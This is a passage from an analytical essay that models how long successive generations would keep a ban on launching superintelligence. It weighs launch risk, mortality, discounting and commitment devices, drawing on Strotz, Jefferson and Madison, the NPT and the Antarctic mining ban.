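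For the main example, with a starting risk of 80%, the bound is 448 years. This is far longer than the actual 42, partly because the proof holds the required reduction in risk at its starting value. In fact, the requirement gets stricter as launch becomes safer, because people then lose more by missing it. The required yearly reduction grows at a rate of at least h₀, or 1.25% a year, and it can never exceed h₀ − m₁. This gives a tighter bound:

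T < (1/h₀) × ln[(h₀ − m₁) / (h₀(1 − p₀) − m₁)].

| Launch risk at the start | Simple bound on the length of the ban | Tighter bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 90 years | 60 years |
| 80% | 448 years | 151 years |
| 90% | 1,680 years | 247 years |
| 94.3% or more | None | None |

The last row covers cases where launch is worth 80 years or less even though success brings 1,400. A starting risk above 94.3% does not by itself make the ban endless, because safety research may lower the risk. But suppose the risk is stuck at 95%. Launching today is then worth 70 years, and the best plan is to launch in ten years, for an average of 70.6. Every population makes that same plan, so launch never happens and each population ends up with 40 years. Delay can therefore be endless even when success would bring enormous gains, if success is unlikely enough.

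### The regress objection

Launch does not always stay three years away in this model, contrary to the worry of a commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper. When the risk is falling and the death rate is constant, later populations confirm the original date. When the risk stays constant too, the best plan is to launch now or never, not in three years, except in an exact tie. Whatever the launch date, the people who live to see it gain (1 − p)/m₁ more years at that point, and the rest die without it. Since nobody's prospects get worse with age, waiting is worthwhile either at every moment or at none.

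But the commenter's objection is right about the ageing population when launch is worth too little. With the risk stuck at 30% and 80 years to gain, the recommended wait is 24 years at every date, as the commenter feared. In the main example, the people alive keep postponing launch, but each postponement is shorter than the last, and the ban ends in year 42.

The commenter attributed the regress to the fact that the model counts only the living, whose average remaining life never changes. But that average is 40 years with or without ageing, so it can't explain why the date slips in one population and not in the other. The populations differ in how the remaining years are spread among people. With a constant death rate, everyone can expect 40 more years, so a launch worth more than 40 years is worth having immediately. In the ageing population, a launch worth between 40 and 80 years is better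 than none, but waiting a little is always better still.

### Decision-makers who are never old

A pause could also become permanent, as Bostrom suggests in his footnote, because the people with influence over deployment are never very old or very sick. Suppose the decision-makers in the 80-year population are always the people aged 30 to 60, and they consider only their own lives. None of them will die in the next 20 years, so they lose nothing by waiting that long. In the main example, they choose to launch in exactly 20 years, when the oldest of them are about to turn 80. Twenty years later, a new set of people aged 30 to 60 makes the same choice. They would do so even if launch had become perfectly safe and still promised 1,400 years, because they can live the 20 years first and still have the 1,400 afterwards. The bound on the length of the ban doesn't apply, because the death rate of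 the people who count is zero.

A presentist also counts the 75-year-olds, so this is not presentism. In the main example, their deaths are the reason waiting eventually does more harm than good. When the decision-makers leave them out, the delay becomes endless instead of lasting 42 years.

In reality, some people between 30 and 60 die each year. Suppose one in 300 decision-makers dies each year, their death rate rises with age, and younger people keep replacing older ones. In the main example, they will delay launch until the risk falls to 20%, which takes 140 years. If they also discount future years at 3%, they will wait until the risk falls to 6%, and the ban will last 257 years. But if they discount at 3% and life after launch is twice as good as life before it, they will accept a risk of 41%, and the ban will last 65 years. Bostrom's mechanism therefore need not make a ban permanent,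 but it could easily make one last several times as long as the whole population would choose.

Bostrom expects competition between several developers would probably prevent endless procrastination, since any of them could go ahead while the others waited. He is more concerned about procrastination by a single dominant actor, or by an international body with broad discretion over timing. An effective superintelligence ban would remove the competition and put whoever could lift it in much the same position as that international body.

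## When one generation supports the ban and the next rejects it

A ban's founders here are everyone alive when it begins, not just the legislators. When births and deaths are the only changes, later people keep the ban longer than the founders wanted. But much else will change over fifty or a hundred years, and later people may reject a ban that the founders supported. Whether that is time inconsistency again depends on what the founders would have wanted for that later date if they had known everything in advance.

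| What changes | Effect on later people | Is it time inconsistency? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch becomes safer | They end the ban | No |
| The population ages | They end the ban sooner | No |
| Ordinary medicine lengthens life | They keep the ban longer | No, unless it mainly helps people born later |
| People born under the ban live worse than the founders | They end the ban sooner | Yes |
| All the founders have died | They care about terms that made no difference to the founders | Only if the founders chose terms that are bad for them |

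### A safer launch

Suppose the launch risk is 54% when a ban begins in 2026, and safety research cuts it by 1% a year. The founders refuse to launch at 54%, but the people of 2060 launch at 38%. The founders would have agreed with that later decision, because the founders still alive in 2060 are older than the rest of the population and die at a higher rate. A risk that is low enough for the population as a whole is therefore more than low enough for them.

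News may also change people's minds. In one scenario of Bostrom's model with safety tests, the same policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years if the system's risk was 1% when it was first ready and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

The launch risk could also rise while the ban is in force. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that lifting it sets off a sudden and more dangerous advance. If so, later people might have good reason to keep a ban that the founders had expected them to end.

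### An older population

Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) reports United Nations figures for 2026 of 132.5 million births and 63.6 million deaths, or 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people, in a population of 8.3 billion with a median age of 31. *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health* (Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same UN projections put the death rate at 9.5 per 1,000 in 2050, when the median age will be 36. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world’s population is expected to change* projects a median age of 42 by 2100.

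None of these sources gives a death rate for 2100, but a rough estimate is possible. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) projects that the population will be shrinking by 12.9 million a year by then, so deaths must exceed births by that number. If births have fallen to about 110 million a year, the death rate will be about 12 per 1,000.

The table puts these death rates into the formula for the launch threshold, p* = (h₀ − m₁)/(h₀ + r).

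| Population | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Threshold if the risk falls 1% a year | Threshold if the risk falls 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World in 2026 | 7.7 | 39% | 6.2% |
| World in 2050 | 9.5 | 45% | 7.6% |
| World in 2100 | about 12 | 51% | 9.6% |
| Bostrom's model | 25 | 69% | 18.6% |

Ageing therefore makes people somewhat more willing to launch. The increase between 2026 and 2050 has the same effect on their decision as about 13 years of safety research if the risk falls by 1% a year, or about two years if it falls by 10%.

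The real world differs more from Bostrom's model. The world's population is young and most deaths are decades away, so the current death rate is less than a third of the one in 40 per year in his model. If safety progress is slow and the risk is 50%, an immediate launch is acceptable in his model, but the actual population of 2026 would do better to wait.

The death rate is rising even though people are living longer. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that global life expectancy will increase from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. But as more people survive to old age and fewer children are born, a larger share of the population is at an age when death is likely. Chang and colleagues separated the two effects and found that the shift towards older ages raises the overall death rate by more than falling death rates at each age lower it.

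In the example with a starting risk of 54%, a population that stayed as young as today's would end the ban around 2058. If the death rate instead rose steadily to the figure projected for 2050, people would end the ban around 2046, about 12 years earlier. In 2050, the ageing population would therefore already have rejected a ban that a younger population would still support.

The founders would not have objected, because they are ageing faster than the population as a whole. Our World in Data expects 130 to 140 million births a year over the coming decades. At that rate, about 3 billion of the 9.7 billion people alive in 2050 will have been born since 2026. Nearly all of that year's 92 million deaths will be among the 6.6 billion surviving founders, whose death rate will be about 13 per 1,000. Their threshold for a launch in 2050 is 53%, compared with 45% for the whole population. On their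 own, the founders would have chosen to launch around 2040.

An ageing population narrows the disagreement described in the previous section, but the founders still want an earlier launch than the people who replace them. The founders could also have foreseen the ageing, since the UN Population Division considers population trends far more predictable than technological change, at least over the next few decades.

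Support for a worldwide ban could fall in one region while rising in another. Pew puts the median age at 19 in Africa and 43 in Europe. According to Chang and colleagues, the death rate is already rising everywhere except in central Asia, where they expect it to fall until 2028, and sub-Saharan Africa, where they expect it to fall until 2047. If each region considered only its own people, then over the next twenty years Europeans would become more willing to launch a superintelligence and sub-Saharan Africans less willing.

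### Longer lives without superintelligence

Narrower AI, which stays legal under the ban, might help to develop drugs against ageing. Success would leave people with less to gain from launch. If medicine halved the projected death rate for 2050, the threshold would fall from 45% to 27%, assuming slow safety progress. A 90% cut would lower it to 2%. If medicine alone brought the death rate down to 1 in 1,400, the threshold would be zero, because launch would offer no extra years and a person who cared only about length of life would accept no risk for it.

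Medicine would have to advance much faster than it does now. Chang and colleagues found that death rates among people aged 70 and over fell by only 0.8% a year in the 2010s. At that pace, halving them would take 86 years.

Bostrom tested what would happen if mortality dropped to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a superintelligent system was ready but before anyone deployed it. He kept the assumption that launch makes life better as well as longer, so people still have a reason to want it. The table compares the best pauses in this case with those for ordinary mortality, again assuming that safety progress is fast at first and then slows.

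| Launch risk when the system is ready | Ordinary mortality, 3% discount rate | Very low mortality, 3% discount rate | Very low mortality, lower discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 26.4 years | 43.0 years |

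The pauses get longer, but even the longest lasts less than half a century. Bostrom says this is because most of the safety gains come early, so a long pause adds little safety, and because people who discount the future don't want to wait decades for a better life.

People who were safe from disease and other catastrophes would have far less reason to hurry, as Bostrom accepts. He writes that if mortality were very low, people with a low discount rate would be willing to wait a long time for the launch risk to become very small. But he adds that even people who no longer died might eventually want to launch if it would make their lives much better, they discounted the future and safety kept improving.

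The timing formula can include both discounting and quality of life:

p* = (h₀ + ρ − q(m₁ + ρ)) / (h₀ + ρ + r).

Here ρ is the discount rate and q is the quality of a year under the ban as a fraction of the quality of a year after launch. Suppose nobody dies except in a failed launch, so both death rates are zero. If life after launch is twice as good, the discount rate is 3% and the risk falls by 1% a year, the threshold is 37%. Immortal people would then accept a risk of death of up to 37% to get a better life sooner. This seems a good reason to doubt that a 3% discount rate describes how immortal people would, or should, value their future.

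Longer lives do not cause time inconsistency if everyone benefits. People can plan for a medical breakthrough they see coming, and if it surprises them, they change their minds because they have learned something. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then postpone launching superintelligence for 50 years, because the extra deaths would be equivalent to less than ten years of waiting at today's death rates.

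But suppose the treatment works only on embryos. The founders keep dying as before, while a growing share of the population has a very low risk of death. The founders would want a launch while some of them were still alive, and the treated generations would rather wait. This conflict is more severe than the one ordinary births cause, because the treated people would still be in no hurry as they aged.

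Narrower AI could also shorten lives, for instance by making biological weapons easier to create. Bostrom thinks that if mortality changes suddenly around the time superintelligence becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than fall. When he doubles the death rate in the same scenario, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% falls from 6.3 years to 2.6.

### Harder lives under the ban

In the cases so far, the founders have always wanted to launch at least as early as the people who came later. But people born under the ban can want to launch earlier than the founders if their lives are worse. Bostrom observes that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain. He also warns that a pause might cause a recession, or require controls that push society toward totalitarianism. The homes and savings the founders already owned might partly protect them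 from these harms.

Suppose that in 2050 the surviving founders live as well as they would after a launch, but people born since 2026 live only half as well. The discount rate is 3% and the launch risk falls by 1% a year. The formula gives these thresholds for ending the ban in 2050:

| Whose lives count | Launch threshold in 2050 |
| --- | --- |
| Surviving founders only | 23% |
| Everyone, if people born since 2026 live as well as the founders | 18% |
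| Everyone, if people born since 2026 live half as well | 28% |

If the launch risk in 2050 is 25%, the founders want to keep the ban, but the population as a whole wants to end it. This is time inconsistency, because telling the founders about this disagreement in advance wouldn't have changed their plan. As presentists, they would have given no weight to the hardship of people who did not yet exist.

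Whether the next generation would reject a ban that the previous one supported depends mostly on economic growth. If narrower AI keeps making each generation richer, people born under the ban will have more to lose than the founders did, and they will want to keep the ban for longer. If the ban brought decades of stagnation, the young would be much more likely to turn against it.

### After the founders have died

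In 2026, fewer than 700,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people are aged 100 or over, according to Statistics Times. Unless medicine changes this, none of the founders will be alive in year 150 of the ban. A presentist in year 0 therefore considers any two plans equally good if they differ only from year 150 onwards. Presentist founders would not care whether the plan includes an exit clause for that year, makes the ban permanent, or requires a launch in year 150 however dangerous it is.

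The people alive in year 150 will care a great deal whether superintelligence is launched. If the launch risk has fallen to 1%, a launch will give them an average of 1,386 years of life, and a permanent ban would take away nearly all of those years. If the risk is 99%, a compulsory launch would leave them with an average of only 14 years.

This is not yet a conflict, because the founders would lose nothing by choosing whatever clause the people of year 150 would want. But presentism gives them no reason to do so, and even a tiny benefit to the living would be reason enough to choose a different clause. Suppose a lobby offers every living person a free cup of coffee in return for a compulsory launch in year 150. By presentist standards, the founders should accept, and the people of year 150 should later try to get out of the deal.

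The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with a similar structure, the philosopher Derek Parfit's Depletion. A community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. Most people think there is a moral reason not to do this. A presentist at the start would see no such reason, unless the decline began within the lifetimes of people already alive.

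In practice, a clause about year 150 might affect the founders too. Some might comply with the ban more willingly if it included an eventual exit. The founders would then have a reason to prefer one clause to another, but only because of its effects on them.

### A ban needs every generation

A ban lasts only if every generation in turn supports it, because each generation that keeps it leaves the next one free to end it. But a single generation can launch superintelligence, and so make the decision for everyone who comes later.

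Suppose each generation independently has a 20% chance of lifting the ban. The ban then has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving four generations and an 11% chance of surviving ten. For the ban to have at least an even chance of lasting ten generations, each generation's chance of lifting it must be at most 6.7%.

Real generations would not be independent, since they would inherit institutions and evidence from their parents. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ban suits its society so well that nobody ever lifts it, and that otherwise each generation has a 40% chance of lifting it. The first generation's chance of lifting the ban is still 20%, but the ban now has about a 50% chance of surviving ten generations. A ban that has lasted for several generations is also more likely to be one that nobody will ever lift.

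Presentists value being able to decide again later, but only to the extent that it helps people now alive. Bostrom's model with safety tests gives an idea of how much it might help them. Being able to run the tests and adjust the launch date to the results raises the expected value of the future for the living by 0.06% to 3.6%, depending on the scenario. He attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. The model doesn't count the value of this flexibility to people not yet born.

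Later opinion is also a biased guide to whether launching was right. If a launch kills everyone, no later generation exists to object. If it succeeds, people live long lives and are probably glad that someone took the risk. In a model with only these two outcomes, nobody would regret a launch afterward, even if the risk of extinction was 90%. But a ban always leaves people who can complain about it. In reality, a launch could also leave people alive but badly off, and they could object.

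Keeping the ban is not fully reversible either, because the next generation can end it but cannot bring back the people who died while it was in force. About 1.7 billion of the people alive in 2026 will have died by 2050.

### Glad of the ban, but against keeping it

Ruth, the girl born ten years into the ban, almost certainly owes her existence to it. At thirty, she may consistently be glad that the founders adopted the ban and campaign to end it. If the launch risk has fallen to 10%, she would live an average of 1,260 more years with a launch, compared with perhaps fifty under the ban, and ending the ban now cannot undo her birth. Similarly, a man whose parents met in a refugee camp can be glad that they were sent there and still want the camp closed.

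Ruth's gladness is weak evidence that the ban was a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Parfit's remark that few of us could claim we would have been born if railways and cars had never been invented. Owing our existence to these inventions doesn't make us all approve of them. If the founders had successfully launched superintelligence in 2026, different children would have been born, and they would have owed their existence to the launch just as Ruth owes hers to the ban.

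The nonidentity problem limits what Ruth can complain about. If her life is worth living, she cannot say that adopting the ban made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. But decisions about the ban after her conception can make her worse off. Suppose launch was already safe enough in year 20, when she was ten, but the government kept the ban. At thirty-five, she develops a fatal disease that superintelligence could have cured. She would have existed whichever way the government decided, so she can say that its decision made her worse off.

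Some of the founders can complain about the original decision. A woman who was seventy in 2026 would have existed with or without the ban. If she dies in year 15, while waiting for a safer launch, the ban may well have left her worse off, even if it was best for the founders as a whole.

Some philosophers think Ruth could object to the original decision too. According to the encyclopedia, they hold that a choice can harm or wrong someone without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On this view, if the founders accepted the free coffee in return for a compulsory launch, the people of year 150 could say the founders had wronged them, even though a different deal would have led to different people being born. A presentist in year 0 cannot take this complaint into account, because the people who would make it do not yet count.

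## Whether one generation can bind the next

So far, each population has chosen its launch date as if its successors would keep it. Founders who expected their successors to change the plan might choose differently on the first day.

### Strotz's three planners

Strotz asked what people do when they keep abandoning their own plans, and described three kinds of planner. The naive planner doesn't notice the problem, so he makes the best plan by today's standard, drops it later and makes another. The second foresees his change of mind and considers only plans he will carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning. The third commits himself in advance so that he can't change the plan later. Strotz did this by having his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments.

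In the main example of the slipping date, where the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, even founders who foresee the delays should adopt the ban. They get 346 expected years if the date slips and only 280 if they launch immediately. The choice is harder when safety research is slower, for example if everyone still lives to 80 but the launch risk starts at 85% and falls by only 0.3% a year.

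| When launch happens | Launch risk by then | Share of founders still alive | Expected years for the founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 85% | 100% | 210 |
| Year 18, the founders' best date | 81% | 78% | 227 |
| Year 37, where the date drifts to | 76% | 54% | 208 |

Naive founders plan to launch in year 18. But the people of year 18 prefer year 27, the people of year 27 prefer year 32, and the launch finally happens in year 37. Founders who could fix the date would choose year 18 and get 227 years. Founders who foresee the delays but can't prevent them would get 210 years by launching immediately and 208 by waiting, so they launch immediately. They accept an 85% risk of killing everyone because they can't make their successors launch in year 18, when the risk would be 81%.

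The margin is less than two years, and slightly faster research would reverse the choice. If the risk fell by 0.4% a year, a drifting ban would give the founders 214 years, and they would keep the ban.

Strotz's example of a family estate is even closer to the ban than his example of the saver. The oldest of several brothers controls the estate's yearly income. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over, with his own favourites among those left. The current head can set up an irrevocable trust, or he can give his favourites extra money now because he knows they will be out of favour later. For the founders, launching immediately corresponds to the second option.

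### What the successors expect

The founders' choice depends on their successors being naive. If the people of year 18 believe they can postpone launch to year 27 and no further, they expect to gain an average of about four years each. But if they realise that the date will drift to year 37, they expect 272.7 years from launching on schedule and 272.2 from postponing, so they would not postpone.

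When everyone correctly predicts what later populations will do, the outcome depends on who can review the ban and when. Suppose that people can lift it only at fixed intervals.

| Time between reviews | When launch happens | Expected years for the founders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | Year 35 | 212 |
| 10 years | Year 30 | 220 |
| 20 years | Year 20 | 227 |
| 40 years | Immediately | 210 |

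These results come from working backwards from the last review. With reviews every ten years, the people of year 40 would launch, since the risk is by then low enough for them. The people of year 30 would also launch, because they get 312.6 years by launching and 311.0 by waiting until year 40. Everyone earlier knows this and prefers to wait for the launch in year 30. With reviews every 40 years, the founders must choose between launching now and launching in year 40, when half of them will be dead.

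The 20-year schedule suits the founders almost perfectly because a review happens to fall near their best date. But it works only if nobody can hold an extra review. The people of year 20 would rather wait about eight more years, and they launch only because the rules would otherwise make them wait twenty more. The founders would therefore have to bind their successors to the schedule, which may be no easier than binding them to a launch date.

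Ekeland and Lazrak studied a similar game between successive governments that decide how much a country saves. Each government can commit its immediate successors for only a vanishingly short time, so it has to guess what later governments will do. A saving rule is an equilibrium if each government finds it best to follow the rule when it expects the others to do so. They proved that the game has a continuum of equilibria, which lead to different long-run levels of capital. For example, suppose individuals discount the future at 3% a year, the government discounts it at 1%, and one person in 50 dies each year. By their formula, the long-run return on capital can settle anywhere between 1.7% and 3%, depending only on what the governments expect of one another.

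The ban also has many equilibria if people can review it at any time. Suppose everyone expects a launch in year 18 and believes that, if that date passes, the next launch will come in year 36.7. The people of year 18 get about 273 years whether they launch or wait, so they have no reason to let the date pass. If they did let it pass, the people alive soon afterwards would do better to wait for the later date, so the belief is correct. An expected launch in year 5 or year 30 would be just as stable, with a slightly different fallback date.

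Ekeland and Lazrak narrow their equilibria by letting governments revise their shared expectations. Governments in the distant future would always agree to save a little more, so only the equilibrium with the most capital remains. This argument doesn't apply directly to a launch, because a country can adjust its saving every year but can launch only once. The founders might still try to influence which date people expect, but they would be relying on a very small incentive, because in this example the people of year 18 would lose almost nothing by missing the date.

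### Short commitments

Governments rarely bind their successors forever, but they often bind them for a year or two. Clymo and Lanteri (2019), in *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment*, showed that this can be enough. In their model, each government inherits the taxes its predecessors set for the next few years and sets the tax for the year after that.

In their model, governments have a reason to break promises because people act on them. A government promises low taxes on capital to encourage investment, and once people have invested, it gains by taxing them. The problem disappears if people can learn everything they need to know about the future from a few years of promised taxes. Each government then keeps the promises it inherits and adds one more, and the country follows the same path as if the first government had decided everything. A single period of commitment is enough in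 several standard models, but no finite period is enough in the most general version. In one calibrated model where short commitments are not enough, one year of commitment still recovers about a third of the welfare that would be lost without commitment, and three years recover about two thirds.

The equivalent for a superintelligence ban would be a notice period, under which people must order a launch some years ahead and nobody can cancel the order. Because people accept more risk in a launch that is years away, a notice period leads to an earlier launch. The table shows the effect in the example with slow research, again with each population naive about its successors.

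| Notice period | When launch happens | Expected years for the founders | Share of the gain from full commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Year 37 | 208 | 0% |
| 1 year | Year 36 | 210 | 11% |
| 3 years | Year 34 | 214 | 30% |
| 10 years | Year 27 | 223 | 80% |
| 18 years | Year 18 | 227 | 100% |

Short commitments therefore help the founders, but they recover much less of the original plan than they do in Clymo and Lanteri's tax model. Every government in that model wants the same thing for the same households, so a chain of short promises can pass on the plan. Under the ban, each population uses its turn to help its own members, and very little of what the founders wanted is passed on. The founders get everything they want only if the notice period is as long as their own best wait, because they can then give the order themselves on the first day.

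An irrevocable order is also dangerous if people learn something during the notice period. Clymo and Lanteri compared commitments that allow for future shocks with commitments that don't. The two performed about equally well when shocks were long-lasting and therefore predictable, but allowing for shocks brought large gains when each year's shock was independent of the last. A ten-year launch order would need at least a clause that cancels it if the system fails its safety tests. The people alive at the time would then have to judge the tests, and if they wanted more time, they could set a standard that no system would pass.

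Even the 18-year order leaves out the people it would hurt most. By year 18, 22% of the population will have been born since the ban began. Each of them would gain about 40 expected years if launch came nine years later, but the order would prevent that delay.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Strotz was willing to let people bind themselves if the commitment began a couple of years in the future. He thought that Mr Smith in the 1950s could judge fairly between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970, since both were far enough away. But the founders of a ban count their own later years and nobody born in the meantime, so they cannot judge fairly between their later selves and those new people.

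In his September 1789 letter from Paris, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson denied that one generation has any right to bind another. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", who may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it outright, and that the dead have no rights over it. From this he concluded that every law and constitution expires when the generation that made it is gone.

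To find out when that is, Jefferson used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 members, which implies an average lifespan of about 26 years, because so many children died. Of these members, 348,417 would be over 21, and half of those adults would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of the adults alive when a law was made would be dead, so he rounded up and set the limit at 19 years.

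The same calculation gives a longer term today. If everyone lived to 80, half of those now over 21 would be dead in 29.5 years.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that a law needs no expiry date if later generations can repeal it. He answered that repealing a law is much harder than letting it lapse. Factions take over assemblies, bribes corrupt them, and representation is unequal, so a law can survive long after most people stop wanting it.

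Jefferson's rule would forbid the deal in which the founders accept free coffee in return for a compulsory launch in year 150. He discusses a very similar bargain, in which Louis XV's generation borrows money from Genoa, spends it on food and drink, and pays nothing for 19 years, after which France owes interest of 12⅝% a year forever. (This is 5% interest, with unpaid interest compounded over the 19 years.) Jefferson says the next generation owes nothing. A presentist in that generation would welcome this rule, but one in Louis XV's generation would see no reason to respect it.

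By coincidence, a 19-year limit would suit the founders in the example with slow research. If the people of year 19 had to choose between launching and renewing the ban for another 19 years, they would launch, since this gives them 276 expected years instead of 275. The founders would then expect 227 years, about as many as if they had fixed the launch date that was best for them. But an expiry date protects the founders only if a short renewal is impossible. If the people of year 19 could renew the ban for just ten years, they would do that instead of launching, because it would give them 280 expected years.

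A launch raises a different problem for Jefferson's principle because, unlike a law, it cannot expire after 19 years.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison answered that Jefferson's idea was a great one but did not fit the way human affairs work. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing a commitment the legislature can't revoke, and ordinary laws, and he objected to putting an expiry date on any of them.

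A constitution that expired regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk leaving the country with no government between one constitution and the next. A generation may make irrevocable commitments, such as public debts, for the sake of people not yet born. Madison gave the example of debts incurred to repel an invasion that would otherwise harm the country for generations. Improvements made by the dead also oblige the living who benefit from them. Madison thought it was enough that the burdens one generation passes on do not exceed the benefits.

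By this standard, the founders of a ban may have a claim on their successors. In the slow example, 22% of the founders die during the first 18 years without getting the chance of a much longer life, but everyone alive in year 18 faces a lower launch risk than the founders did. If the founders agreed to wait on the understanding that launch would come in year 18, the survivors could say that they risked dying for a safer launch and are entitled to have it on time. But people born under the ban never agreed to this, and it is unclear whether a four-percentage-point reduction in risk is enough reason for them to accept a launch they think is too early.

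Madison's objection to letting ordinary laws expire is practical. If property laws lapsed every 19 years, people would fight over what should replace them, and property would lose value as the date approached. A ban with a known expiry date could cause similar trouble. Companies would have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare systems in the final years so they could launch first.

He also argued that the same factions and obstacles Jefferson said made old laws hard to repeal would make expiring laws hard to renew. If a legislature accidentally lets a law lapse, it can usually pass it again the next month, but it might not have that chance with a superintelligence ban.

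Madison's alternative is tacit assent, which means that if people could repeal a law and do not, we may assume they accept it. Political deadlock then keeps the ban in place, which favours people who want to keep it, whereas under Jefferson's rule deadlock lets it expire. If the population changes only through births and deaths, later populations want to wait longer than the founders did, so tacit assent favours them over the founders, and an expiry date does the opposite.

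### Two prohibitions with review clauses

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Article X required the members to meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, according to the text on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Article X did not offer the option of ending the treaty. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote, according to the United Nations' *2005 NPT Review Conference*. As a result, later generations have no scheduled decision about how long the treaty should last.

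The members still review the treaty every five years, but these reviews need not lead to anything. According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, both the 2015 review conference and the one after it ended without agreement on substance. A country can also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The ban on mining in Antarctica is much harder to escape. In 1988, governments finalised an agreement that would have permitted regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to bring it into force, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. In 1991, governments adopted a protocol that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. Until 2048, they can change it only if all the Consultative Parties (the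 countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs) agree, according to notes on Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*.

Many people believe that the mining ban expires in 2048. In fact, it has no expiry date, and there will be a review only if one of these countries asks for it. Article 25 of the protocol, in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), sets out what happens next:

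- A majority of all parties must adopt any change, including three quarters of the countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991.
- Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties must then ratify it, including every one of those from 1991.
- A change that lifts the mining ban must include binding rules for deciding whether any mining is acceptable.
- If an adopted change has not taken effect within three years, any country may give notice and leave two years later.

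In the population where everyone lives to 80, 58% of the original adults are still alive after 25 years, so a review on the nuclear treaty's schedule gives most of them a say. Only 15% are alive after 50 years, so in a review on the Antarctic schedule, a large majority of voters were children or not yet born when the ban began.

For the founders of a superintelligence ban, the Antarctic terms could be worse than having no ban. In the main example, with a starting risk of 80%, they would get 305 expected years from a launch in year 50. If a deadlock over ratification kept the first country from leaving until year 55, they would get 272, less than the 280 from launching on the first day.

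The exit rules also determine which country's people count most in deciding when the ban ends. Suppose each country counts only its own citizens, and the risk again starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year. If all countries were counted together, with 12.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the ban would end in year 42. But a country with an older population and 15 deaths per 1,000 would want to launch in year 34, and one with a younger population and 8 deaths per 1,000 would wait until year 68. If any country can withdraw and launch, as the nuclear treaty's exit clause would allow, the ban ends in year 34. If every country has to agree to end it, as in Antarctica before 2048, it lasts until year 68.

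### How the proposed bans would end

The American bill to ban superintelligence, introduced by Sanders and Casar, would be an ordinary statute, so a later Congress could repeal it by passing another. This leaves the decision to whoever is alive at the time, which favours later populations over the ban's founders. But deadlock in Congress could keep the ban in force after everyone alive would be better off without it, the kind of outcome Jefferson feared.

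Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want an international treaty. They offer *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website to illustrate what it might contain. According to Bostrom, they propose that the treaty have unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

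If the risk of a launch is 99%, every population prefers the ban, so a treaty with no end date need not set one generation against another. If the risk falls far enough that some populations want a launch, they come into conflict with those who want to wait, and the treaty favours the latter. How strongly it does so depends on how easily members can amend it or leave.

Bostrom's worry about endless delay under an international body applies to a treaty like this. He thinks a national moratorium is also more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. He contrasts both with a pause by a single leading developer, which ends by itself when a competitor catches up. That kind of pause would seldom last long enough to cause conflict between generations.

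Other proposals make the end of the ban depend on safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement is meant to hold until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks such as human extinction, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes as the most likely kind of outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

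Which generations a safety condition favours depends on how strict it is. Suppose experts will call a launch safe once the risk is down to 1%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this takes 37 years, compared with about 15 years if each population decides for itself. If it starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, it takes 436 years. The people alive at the end get a launch with only a 1% risk, but by presentist standards everyone who was alive between year 42 and the last decades of the ban would have done better to launch sooner. Bostrom thinks that permitting a launch once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria would be hard to specify precisely enough.

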